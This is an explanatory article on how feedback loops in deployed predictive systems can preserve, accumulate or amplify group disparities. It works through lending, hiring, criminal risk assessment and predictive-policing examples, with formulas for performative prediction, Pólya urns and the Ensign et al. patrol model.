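# How small disparities grow in deployed AI systems, and why the long-run effects are hard to measure

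## What feedback means in a deployed AI system

Organisations use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, whom a recruiter interviews, where police patrol and which news stories a person sees. Most of these systems use a predictive model, which is a program fitted to past cases that takes recorded facts about a new case and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will repay. Feedback arises when decisions based on those predictions change the people the model is later applied to, or the records about them. A difference between groups that is negligible in any single decision can then grow or fade over many decisions. Researchers study this under several names, including long-term fairness and performative prediction. Most of what they know comes from mathematics and simulation, because long studies of deployed systems are scarce.

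In a hypothetical case, a bank's model predicts each applicant's probability of repayment, and the bank lends to anyone above 60%. It refuses a woman who scores 59% and lends to a man who scores 61%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes most automated decision-making in this form, where a model makes a prediction from a set of features and a cut-off turns that prediction into a decision.

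Over the next year he makes twelve payments on time, and each one improves his credit record. She has no loan payments to report, puts a car repair on an expensive credit card, and pays late once. When both apply again, he scores 68% and she scores 56%, so the bank refuses her a second time. By the third year the bank has refitted its model to its own recent loans, few of which went to people with records like hers. He now scores 73% and she scores 52%, and the bank refuses her again. The gap between their scores has grown from two points to twenty-one without anyone at the bank doing anything unusual.

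Deployment begins when the bank starts acting on the model's predictions. A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change the inputs or training data it later receives. Here, a refusal weakens the applicant's record, which then lowers their score. Retraining means refitting the model to data gathered since deployment. The time horizon is the period over which someone counts the effects. In this example, extending it from one decision to three years changes the result from two points to twenty-one.

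A disparity is a difference between groups in decisions, errors or outcomes, so a difference between two people is not enough. If one group has more members just under the cut-off, many such differences add up to a disparity. The type of disparity matters because a bank can approve two groups at equal rates and still make more mistakes about one of them.

Analysts usually test such a model by running it on a fixed set of old applications with known results and comparing the groups, which leaves out feedback. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call the property being tested static fairness, because it assumes a constant environment and is measured at a single point in time. Repeating the test does not solve the problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that fairness in every round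 of decisions does not guarantee fairness in the long run, and adds that past decisions determine which data the decision-maker has, which can hide the unfairness.

### Where a decision can come back in

Engineers call a system closed-loop when its outputs return as inputs, and open-loop when they don't. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies these terms to automated decisions and identifies five parts of the process that a decision can alter.

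| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and later recordings come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | What a person is actually like | A news recommender shifts a reader's opinions through the articles it shows |
| Feature | What the file says about a person | A borrower repays an approved loan and her credit score rises |
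| Outcome | The result the model is trying to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
| Model | The data for the next training run | A hiring model receives performance records only for people the firm hired |

The individual and feature loops are hard to distinguish in practice. An admissions rule may lead a student to learn more mathematics, which changes the student, or to practise test technique, which mostly changes the student's file. Pagan and colleagues call such deliberate responses adversarial, meaning only that the applicant's aims differ from the institution's, not that the applicant is malicious.

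Lending alone can produce all five loops at once. A refusal can damage a person's finances, lower her score, discourage her from applying again and leave the bank without a repayment record for her, while a loan approved at a high interest rate can cause the default that the rate was meant to cover. Which loops are present therefore depends on what the decision causes in the world, which cannot be determined from the software. The list came from discussions and a check against 27 papers, so it covers the cases in that literature but does not rule out a sixth loop.

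Neither retraining nor change over time is enough to create a feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues count a bank's system as open-loop with a memory if the bank retrains on records it would have received whatever it had decided. A population can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital deploys a model. An analyst who sees a gap widen after deployment therefore has to work out how much of the widening the system caused.

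Nor does a loop have to make things worse. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two hospital models. One predicts death; doctors who see a high risk may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies as predicted. The other predicts readmission; a high risk prompts follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The first prediction is self-fulfilling and the second self-negating. (Engineers would call the first loop positive and the second negative, meaning that one reinforces a change and the other dampens it. Other writers use "negative feedback" for any loop with bad results, which causes endless confusion.)

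Pagan and colleagues also simulated each loop separately in a recommender with 1,000 users, two groups and a single item to recommend. The sampling loop created an imbalance between groups that had started almost equal in size. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and the less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps, then stayed at that size. Under the feature loop, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but new clicks corrected nearly all of the error. Under the model loop, the prediction error disappeared quickly for the more interested group and much later for the other, because the system recorded responses only from people to whom it recommended the item.

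These results depend heavily on the simulation's rules. The 89 comes partly from an assumption that each newcomer joins a group with a probability equal to that group's current share of users. The runs show that such outcomes are possible but don't measure how common they are. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to rule out a general law. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes feedback as intensifying all seven of the biases it lists, which looks too strong as a general claim about feedback.

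### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a compact mathematical form for the bank's problem. It calls a prediction performative when the prediction influences the thing it predicts. A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of cases, meaning people's features together with their outcomes, that results when an organisation acts on model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution D, whereas here the distribution depends on the model in use.

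Let ℓ(z; θ) be the penalty for the model's error on a case z. The quantity that matters after deployment is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The symbol θ appears twice, once for the model whose errors are measured and once for the model that shapes the data. A bank that tests a new model θ′ on data gathered under the old model θ measures the new model's error on D(θ). After deployment, the error depends on D(θ′) instead. For example, the new model might mark some borrowers as risky, leading the bank to charge them more interest. The higher rate pushes some of them into default, so predictions that were accurate at the old rates are now too optimistic.

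The standard response is to retrain. In each round the bank picks the model with the smallest average error on the data its last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles if the penalty function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and the population does not react too sharply to a change of model. Without those conditions, it can fail to settle. A model it settles on is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it generates returns the same model. In dynamical systems, this is called a fixed point.

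A stable model is not necessarily the best one. "Performative Prediction" illustrates this with a biased coin, but the example is easier to follow as a loan. Suppose X is +1 for one group of borrowers and −1 for another. The model predicts a repayment probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ sets the difference between the groups that would exist anyway and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome, perhaps through the interest rate.

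With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, if the bank predicts 50% for everyone, the groups repay at 70% and 30%. The bank fits a model to that data and predicts 70% and 30%, but acting on those predictions moves repayment to 74% and 26%. Retraining moves it again, to 74.8% and 25.2%. The process converges on θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the bank predicts 75% and 25% and the groups repay at those rates.

The performative risk, with squared error as the penalty, is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third, rather than at the stable point. At this value, the bank predicts repayment rates of about 83% and 17% for the two groups, which actually repay at about 77% and 23%. Each prediction is off by nearly seven points, but the average squared error is 0.183, lower than the 0.188 at the stable point. The error is lower because the more extreme model pushes repayment rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier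 to predict.

So "best" here means best for the forecaster's accuracy. The gap in repayment between the groups is 40 points when the bank treats everyone alike, 50 at the stable point and 53 at the optimum. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the work that followed, distinguishes two ways of reducing error. Learning fits the model to current conditions, and steering moves people towards conditions that suit the model. The survey also compares stable points to echo chambers. A bank at θ = 0.25 can collect fresh data every month and find its predictions confirmed every time, although its own pricing accounts for 10 points of the 50-point gap.

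The basic framework fits the loan applicant badly in one respect. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the map D(θ) has no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution, however long it has been in use. But the applicant's record is worse after two refusals than after one, even if the model hasn't changed. Extensions of the framework add memory, which is needed to model effects that build up over years.

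### Persistence, accumulation and amplification

"Perpetuating", "compounding" and "amplifying" inequality are different processes, though people use the words interchangeably when they talk about algorithms. Suppose the average credit scores of two groups start 10 points apart.

If the gap between two groups' scores is still 10 points after every round of lending, the disparity persists. The bank may be reproducing a difference in income that it did nothing to create. If a fixed flaw, such as a mistake in how the bank records one group's earnings, lowers that group's scores by another 2 points each year, the disparity accumulates at a constant rate, from 10 points to 12, 14 and then 16. Amplification is the growth of a disparity from one round to the next because of feedback. It happens here if lower scores lead to refusals, which lower the scores further. If the gap grows by 20% a year,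 it goes from 10 points to 12, 14.4 and then 17.3.

The accumulating gap and the amplifying gap are identical after one year and differ by less than half a point after two. After ten years, the accumulating gap is 30 points and the amplifying gap is 62. A short study could hardly tell them apart, yet they need different fixes. Correcting the earnings records immediately stops the accumulating gap from growing, but the amplifying gap keeps growing from its current size until someone weakens the link between scores and refusals.

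Real systems may also shift between regimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, found that amplification could subside for a while and then intensify again as the pattern of recorded crime changed.

A gap can also widen without anyone becoming worse off. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, distinguish changes within one life from changes in the distance between lives, and point out that the distance can grow while both people gain, provided one gains faster. The woman in the loan example becomes worse off in absolute terms. But if one group's scores rise by 5 points while another's rise by 15, the disparity grows by 10 even though both groups improve.

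Sociologists described the underlying idea, cumulative advantage, long before people worried about algorithms. In 1968 Robert Merton used Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to argue, in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and that recognition brings better facilities, which make further achievement easier. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he added a qualification that discussions of runaway algorithms often lack. He wrote that the gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes", and that projecting early exponential growth forward is notoriously misleading.

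Work in sociology also shows that diverging records cannot, on their own, establish that early success caused later success. *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) proves this by comparing two processes. In the first, someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn that starts with one black ball and one red, and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each black ball stands for a success and makes the next success more likely, so this is pure cumulative advantage. In the second, each person has a fixed chance of success, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and no attempt influences the next. The two processes generate sequences with exactly the same probabilities, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however many people it covers.

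The result extends well beyond urns. For any process in which the past shapes the future, hidden fixed traits could have produced the same records, as long as the influence of those traits may vary over time. The woman's file, with its three refusals, would look the same whether she was a poor risk all along or the bank's first refusal made her one. To find out which, the bank would have to lend to a random selection of applicants who score 59% and compare their later records with those of the people it turned away.

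## How a small difference becomes a large one

The gap between the two loan applicants grew because each refusal weakened the next application. A gap can also grow without feedback when people have to pass several selections in a row. Suppose an employer puts applicants through ten stages, from a CV filter to a final interview, and each stage passes 90% of the men who reach it and 88% of the women. Then 34.9% of men (0.9¹⁰) and 27.9% of women (0.88¹⁰) pass all ten. Women are about 2% less likely than men to pass each stage, but about 20% less likely to pass the whole process.

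That last figure falls just below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a guideline in American employment law. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, according to the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law. Each of the ten stages passes this test easily on its own, and a process with only the first nine would also pass, at 0.82. Adding the tenth stage, which is no more biased than the others, brings the whole process below the threshold.

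The guidelines deal with part of this problem. They start with the selection rates of the whole process, which they call the "bottom line", and call for a check of the individual stages if the whole has an adverse impact. In this example, the check would find ten stages with a ratio of 0.98 each, none of which stands out as the cause. A software vendor that tests only its own CV filter would miss the problem. Agencies may depart from the 80% line. They may act on a smaller difference if it is significant both statistically and practically, and may disregard a larger one that rests on small numbers.

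Whether the gap keeps growing depends on the measure. In percentage points, it peaks at 7.1 after nine stages and then shrinks, because few people of either sex are left. After thirty stages, 4.2% of men and 2.2% of women remain. The gap is back to 2 points, but a woman's chance of getting through all thirty stages is about half a man's.

The multiplication also assumes that passing one stage is unrelated to a person's chances at the next. If all ten stages measured the same thing, everyone who passed the first would pass the rest, and the final ratio would still be 0.98. Real processes fall between these two extremes. If the early stages are biased against women, the women who pass them may be stronger candidates than the men, which would narrow the gap at any later stage that assesses people fairly.

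### Feedback on the gap

With feedback, the size of the gap in one round affects its size in the next. The simplest equation for this is

g(t+1) = a·g(t) + s

Here g(t) is the gap after t rounds. The gain, a, is the factor by which one round of feedback multiplies the gap, and s is the amount added each round regardless of the gap's size, for example by a recurring mistake in one group's records. The table shows three cases, each starting from a gap of 1 point.

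| Gain a | Push s | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 51 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 11.5 |

In the first case the gap levels off at 10, because at that size the feedback removes 1 point per round and the push adds 1 point. Whenever the gain a is between 0 and 1, a push of s makes the gap settle at s/(1 − a). A larger gap shrinks to the same level, so in the first case a gap of 30 would fall to 10. The loan model in *Performative Prediction* has a gain of 0.2 and a push of 40 points, so its repayment gap settles at 50.

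With a gain of exactly 1, the gap grows by the same amount each round. With a gain of 1.05 and no push, equal groups stay equal, but any gap between them grows by 5% a round. Of the three cases, only this one counts as amplification, and its gap is the smallest for the first ten rounds.

The right remedy depends on the gain. When it is 0.9, ending the push is enough, since the gap then halves about every seven rounds. Lowering the gain to 0.8 would also help, by cutting the final gap from 10 to 5. When the gain is 1.05, a one-off correction only delays the growth. A 1-point gap reduced to 0.1 returns to 1 within 48 rounds. Whether the gain is above or below 1 also determines whether a service that works slightly worse for one group will keep losing that group's users.

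A real gap can't grow by 5% a round forever. Two approval rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, and a 1-point gap growing at that pace would pass 100 after 95 rounds. The growth rate has to fall well before then, because once a bank refuses nearly everyone in a group, it has few people left to start refusing.

Other forces can lower the gain much earlier:

- New data can correct a mistake, as clicks did in the simulated recommender that underestimated one group's interest. This works only if the system keeps collecting data about that group.
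- A rival lender that notices a refused group repays well can profit by lending to it.
- Records expire, so an old default eventually drops off a credit file.
- Newcomers dilute the gap. If a fifth of the population leaves each round and the people who replace them show no gap, the average gap shrinks by a fifth, which turns a gain of 1.05 into 0.84.

### Chance that lasts

The gain equation leaves out randomness, but real decisions involve some, and feedback can make the effects of luck permanent. The standard model of this is Pólya's urn, the red-and-black urn used earlier to illustrate cumulative advantage, where each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn.

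The average share of red balls, taken over all possible sequences of draws, stays at a half. The first draw moves the share to either two thirds or one third with equal probability, and those average to a half. Each later draw also leaves the average unchanged. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Yet the share in any particular urn drifts away from a half and then settles down, because each draw matters less as the urn fills. The hundredth draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share always converges to a random value, which for this urn is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Economists who rediscovered the effect called it lock-in.

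So two people who start with identical chances can end up with very different chances in the long run. If each has an urn like this, their final shares of red balls will differ by 33 percentage points on average. The first draw matters a lot, because if it is red, red has a three-in-four chance of a lasting majority.

The spread of results depends on how many balls each draw adds. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) states that with w white and b black balls at the start and Δ added each time, the final share of white follows a beta distribution with parameters w/Δ and b/Δ. The final shares cluster around the starting share when Δ is small compared with the starting numbers, and near 0 and 1 when it is large.

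Luck of this kind separates individuals much more than it separates large groups. If two groups each have a thousand people, and each person has their own urn, the lucky and unlucky cases nearly cancel, and the group averages typically end about a point apart. Chance can produce a lasting disparity between groups if a whole group shares one urn, as each district does in some models of police patrols.

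A slight change to the rules removes the lock-in. In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the colour that was not drawn. In Pemantle's example, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and 1 of the other, and the share of red still ends up at exactly a half. This happens because, whenever the urn is uneven, the new balls are on average slightly closer to an even split than the urn is. When the urn is 70% red, for example, the new balls are on average 69.96% red, so the share of red tends to fall slightly.

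The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn color and 1 of the other, the expected distance from a half halves only after the urn's contents have grown roughly 10¹⁵⁰-fold, to far more balls than there are atoms in the observable universe. If each draw adds 2 balls and 1 instead, the distance halves each time the contents grow a little less than threefold. A damping force can therefore guarantee equality in the long run but make no practical difference within anyone's lifetime.

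### Repeated risk assessments

American courts and parole officers use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Developers usually test these tools by scoring a group of people once and counting rearrests over the next year or two. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, uses Pólya's urn to argue that such tests miss the effects of assessing the same person repeatedly. In the model, each assessment labels a defendant high-risk or low-risk, and a high-risk label raises the chance of another. For example, stricter supervision after a high-risk label might cause someone to lose a job, and the next assessment counts unemployment as a risk factor.

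Thirty simulated defendants each start with a 50% chance of a high-risk label and go through fifteen assessments. The number of balls added per draw, k, represents how strongly one decision affects the next. When k is 0.1, one high-risk label raises the chance of a second from 50% to 52%, and everyone stays fairly close to 50%. When k is 10, the first label raises the chance of a second to 92%, and most of the defendants end up near 0% or 100%, although they started out identical.

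The paper's abstract also claims that a bias between groups too small to detect in one test can grow into a visible difference after several decisions. The thirty defendants in these runs aren't divided into groups, so the runs can't support that claim. An earlier undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), does simulate groups. It first gives Black defendants a higher starting risk than white defendants and leaves the urn's rules unchanged. The expected gap between the groups then stays constant, because the urn is a martingale.

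The thesis then puts the bias into every assessment. A weight of 0.01 pulls each Black defendant's risk towards 1 and each white defendant's towards 0. The model's formula implies an average gap of 1 percentage point after the first biased update, 10 after the tenth and 39 after the fiftieth. A one-point gap could easily go unnoticed, because detecting it reliably would take tens of thousands of people.

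This is accumulation, although Laufer describes it as bias amplifying. The average gap follows the gain equation with a gain of 0.99 and a push of 1 point, so each round adds slightly less than the one before. The result depends on the model's very long memory. With the same push and a gain of 0.8, the gap would never exceed 5 points. Some real tools have shorter memories. Laufer notes that the Public Safety Assessment, which many courts use before trial, includes whether a defendant missed a court date in the past two years. Laufer also found in Philadelphia court records that longer sentences led to more incarceration later, which is evidence of some feedback but doesn't provide a realistic value for k.

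### A simulated career ladder

*Male-Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996) describes the best-known simulation of accumulating bias, which models promotions in a company with eight levels. The company had 500 posts at the bottom and 10 at the top, with equal numbers of men and women at every level. Employees left at random, and those with the highest performance scores moved up to fill the gaps. The only difference between the sexes was a small bonus added to men's scores. By the time the whole original workforce had been replaced, women held 35% of the top posts if the bonus accounted for 1% of the variation in scores, and 29% if it accounted for 5%.

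A difference between men and women that accounts for one per cent of the variation in scores amounts to a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman about 56% of the time. The difference matters most among the highest scores. If a firm picked everyone more than two standard deviations above the average in a single selection, women would make up 38% of those picked. A good part of the effect may therefore come from how few positions there are at the top, and less from repeated promotion than people who cite the study tend to assume.

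Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, reran the simulation and found that the male advantage takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles to build up and requires a constant difference in average ratings, the same spread of ratings for both sexes, and a low, steady rate of random departures. The advantage shrinks when more people leave, or when departures depend more on performance. A difference in spread can matter more than a difference in averages. If men's and women's scores had the same average but men's varied 20% more, women would be 32% of those above the two-standard-deviation mark. Meldgin and colleagues suggest that developing and recognising talented staff might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in ratings, although that advice also rests on a simulation.

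Small rating biases may also be too weak to explain the companies that inspired the model. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) modeled firms with between 757 and 27,531 managers. Even when bias accounted for 5% of the variation, women held more than the 17% of upper posts that the researchers were trying to reproduce. The researchers then split jobs into line roles, which run the main business, and staff roles, which support it. With both the split and the bias, women still held 19% to 27% of the posts just below chief executive, but only 5% of chief executive posts in the large firms and 10% in the small ones. Small firms have fewer levels, so each career passes through fewer competitions.

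How often a bias occurs can matter more than how large it is. *Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) replaced the single bonus with six specific biases, such as giving women less credit when a project succeeds. Projects succeeded at random, and men gained on average about 3% more credit than women for a success, yet men came to dominate the upper levels when all six biases applied. The small biases that applied to nearly every project had the largest effect. Important "stretch" projects counted three times as much as ordinary ones, but they were too rare to change the balance at every level.

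In this simulation, the women who reached the top had better records than the men at the same level, because they had needed more successes to get there. An auditor who looked only at senior staff might therefore conclude that the company favoured neither sex, or even that it favoured women.

None of these models establishes what happens in actual firms. In *Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions*, Kordsmeyer et al. (2026) report that men get more promotions even when performance ratings barely differ. Tiny rating gaps might be adding up over the years, or managers might be treating equal ratings differently when they decide whom to promote. A company would need to follow the same people through several rounds of ratings and promotions to find out which.

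### What a forecast needs

To predict how a gap will develop, an analyst needs a precise estimate of the gain, the factor by which the gap is multiplied each round. If a gap starts at 5 points and nothing else adds to it, gains of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 produce gaps of 4.75, 5 and 5.25 points after one round, which few studies could tell apart. After fifty rounds, the gaps are 0.4, 5 and 57 points.

The analyst also has to count rounds, which can vary greatly in length. Fifty annual promotion cycles take longer than a career, while a recommender that retrains every night completes fifty rounds in about seven weeks. Meldgin and colleagues' finding that decades are necessary is therefore a strong objection to the promotion model but a weaker one to a fast automated system, provided each of its rounds has a comparable effect.

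The forces that slow growth are the hardest part to estimate, because many of them are weak while the gap is small. Suppose a 1-point gap begins with a gain of 1.05, and the gain falls steadily towards 1 as the gap approaches a ceiling of 40 points. After ten rounds, the gap is within 0.05 of a point of what it would be if the gain had stayed at 1.05. After fifty rounds it is about 9 points, compared with 11.5 at a constant gain, and after a hundred it is about 31, compared with an impossible 131. Early measurements therefore give almost no indication of where the growth will stop.

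## Systems that learn only where they act

New data can shrink a gap only if the system keeps collecting it, and many systems collect data only where they act. A bank sees repayments from the people it lends to, and a police force sees what its officers come across on patrol.

Suppose a bank lends to any group it expects to repay at least 60% of the time, and two groups would each repay at 70%. The bank starts out wrong about both, expecting 80% from one and 55% from the other. It lends to the first group, sees 30% of the loans fail, and lowers its estimate to 70%. It never lends to the second group, so that estimate stays at 55%. Optimistic mistakes bring in the data that correct them, and pessimistic ones don't. (When the missing data are outcomes like these repayments, researchers speak of selective labels.)

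The bank could find out by lending to some of the second group anyway. This would be exploration, which means choosing an option of uncertain value to learn about it. Exploitation means choosing whatever looks best so far. The bank expects to lose money on the extra loans, and it might not learn anything useful from them. But a bank that never explores can be wrong about a whole group for years, even if its decisions are sensible given the evidence it has.

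### Patrols that create records

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, and police use the forecasts to plan patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with a probability equal to its share of all crime records so far. If A has 60 of the 100 records, the officer goes there with a probability of 60%. If the officer finds a crime, the visited area gains one record. The other area gains none that day, even if crimes happened there. The model is a Pólya urn in which a draw adds a ball only when the officer finds a crime.

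The model makes an assumption favorable to the police, that officers find crime in exact proportion to how much there is. It also assumes that an area with half the crime should get half the patrols. A police chief who would rather send every officer to the area with the most crime wouldn't count a lopsided result as a failure.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split depends on the starting records and on luck. Starting from 60 records in A and 40 in B, A's share of patrols settles at 60% on average, and between 50% and 70% in about 95% of runs, so the loop mostly preserves the initial imbalance. An officer who visited both areas equally often would soon discover that they were alike, but this officer goes to A more often and so records more crime there.

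The result is more extreme when the rates differ. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. On the paper's definition, B should get 52.4% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100% instead, because B's chance of producing the next record is always slightly higher than its share of existing records. When B has 60% of the records, for example, the next record has a 62.3% chance of coming from B.

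### How long the takeover takes

The theorem describes what happens as the number of patrols grows without limit, so it is not a forecast for one year, or even for a century. The speed comes from following the average behaviour of the urn. Let a and b be the numbers of records for the two areas. An average patrol adds 0.10·a/(a + b) records to A and 0.11·b/(a + b) to B. In proportion to what each area already has, B's records therefore always grow 1.1 times as fast as A's, which gives

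b/a = (b₀/a₀) × (a/a₀)^0.1

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting numbers. If the areas start level, the ratio reaches 2 to 1 when A's records have multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For B to get 90% of the patrols, A's records would have to multiply about 3.5 billion times.

With ten records each at the start, the records take about 288,000 patrols to reach a ratio of 2 to 1. One officer making one patrol a day would need 790 years, and a force making a hundred a day would need about eight. The ratio grows much faster when the difference in crime is larger. With rates of 10% and 20%, the same starting records reach 2 to 1 after about 250 patrols.

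Real software often trains only on recent data, and forgetting older records also has a large effect. Suppose each record has a 1% chance of disappearing each day. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the number of records in the urn then levels off at about ten, and the ratio between the areas doubles roughly every two years.

With so few records, though, chance can outweigh the difference in crime. Once an area's last record disappears, the officer never goes back there. If both areas start with the same number of records, a rough calculation suggests that this happens to B, the area with more crime, in nearly four cases out of ten, and the area with less crime then gets every patrol. Discarding old records makes patrols concentrate in one area sooner, but it also removes the guarantee that this will be the area with more crime.

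### When residents report crime too

A burglary victim who calls the police creates a record whether or not an officer was nearby. Ensign and colleagues add such reports to the model and find that they weaken the feedback without removing it entirely. How much they weaken it depends on the weight, w, that the system gives to officers' own discoveries, with 1 − w going to reports. In the long run, A's share of patrols, x, has to match A's share of the new records:

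x = [0.10·w·x + 0.10·(1 − w)] / [w·(0.10·x + 0.11·(1 − x)) + 0.21·(1 − w)]

Solving this for different weights gives B's long-run share, which should be 52.4%.

| Weight on officers' discoveries | Long-run share of patrols for B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 62.4% |
| 99% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 100% |

At equal weights, the distortion is barely more than a point. Ensign and colleagues rightly emphasise that reports don't fully solve the problem, but in this example even a modest share of reported crime prevents runaway feedback. A police force therefore most needs to know how much of its data comes from its own patrols. That share may be very small for burglary, but officers' own activity produces most records of drug offences, because these seldom have a victim who calls.

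The results in the table also depend on residents reporting crime in proportion to how much occurs, regardless of where the police go. If people in one area distrust the police and rarely call, the reports shift patrols towards a split that doesn't match where crime occurs.

### The Oakland simulation and the repair

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn with data from Oakland, California, giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, the next had 379, and an area they picked at random had 7. Estimates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would send 57% of them to the top area when it is paired with the second, and 61% when it is paired with the random one.

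When the simulation used only officers' discoveries, it ended up sending nearly every patrol to the top area in both pairings. In the second pairing, the top area already had 99% of the records on the first day, so the feedback loop could add only one percentage point, and past policing accounted for the rest. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the model's formula gives the top area long-run shares of about 60% and 66%, which are three and five percentage points too high.

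They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system that treats crime rather like earthquakes, with each incident raising the risk of aftershocks nearby. Its forecast for an area at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, tᵢ is the time of each past incident, θ sets how much an incident adds to the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that addition fades. In 300 simulated years, with the software retrained daily on the previous 180 days, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run and didn't settle at the correct split. The urn model also gets the split wrong, but there one area ends up with everything.

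The proposed repair discards a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled areas. When an officer finds a crime in one area, the force keeps the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the force keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's. If A's share is x, A gains records at the rate 0.10·x(1 − x) and B at 0.11·(1 − x)x. The x(1 − x) cancels, so new records arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 however uneven the patrols are. The force only filters the software's input, so it doesn't need to change the software itself. It doesn't filter reports from residents, because those don't depend on patrols. With the repair, the simulated urns moved to the correct shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them.

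The filter discards 82% of the crimes officers find when patrols split 90 to 10, and 98% when they split 99 to 1, so it learns most slowly when the system is most wrong. Ensign and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have an equivalent method, which keeps every record but gives less weight to those from places that get more visits. However, the estimate may then depend on a few heavily weighted records from the less-patrolled area.

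The correction accounts only for how often officers visit, not for what they do when they get there. If officers in B stop more people and record twice as many offences for the same amount of crime, the corrected system will settle on twice as many patrols for B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail when discovered or reported crime doesn't track actual crime. The correction also needs some patrols in every area, because weighting can't replace records that were never made.

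The model also leaves out deterrence, even though deterrence is a main reason for sending patrols. If officers' presence prevents crime, an area with many patrols will produce fewer records per visit, and the loop will partly correct itself.

### Evidence from two cities

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016). They gave a public version of PredPol's algorithm the city's 2010 drug records and compared its forecasts for 2011 with a map of estimated drug use, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The records were already concentrated in West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The Markup (2021) reported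 that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

Up to this point the simulation shows persistence, as the software reproduces a skew in the records. Lum and Isaac then added the assumption that extra patrols lead to more recorded crime. The forecasts moved further away from estimated drug use and kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods. This is amplification, but it follows from that assumption, and the simulation can't show how strong the effect is in Oakland.

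According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it doesn't forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good objection to treating the simulation as a description of PredPol's customers, but it does much less to defend any police force that includes drug offences in its data. Others objected that the software uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

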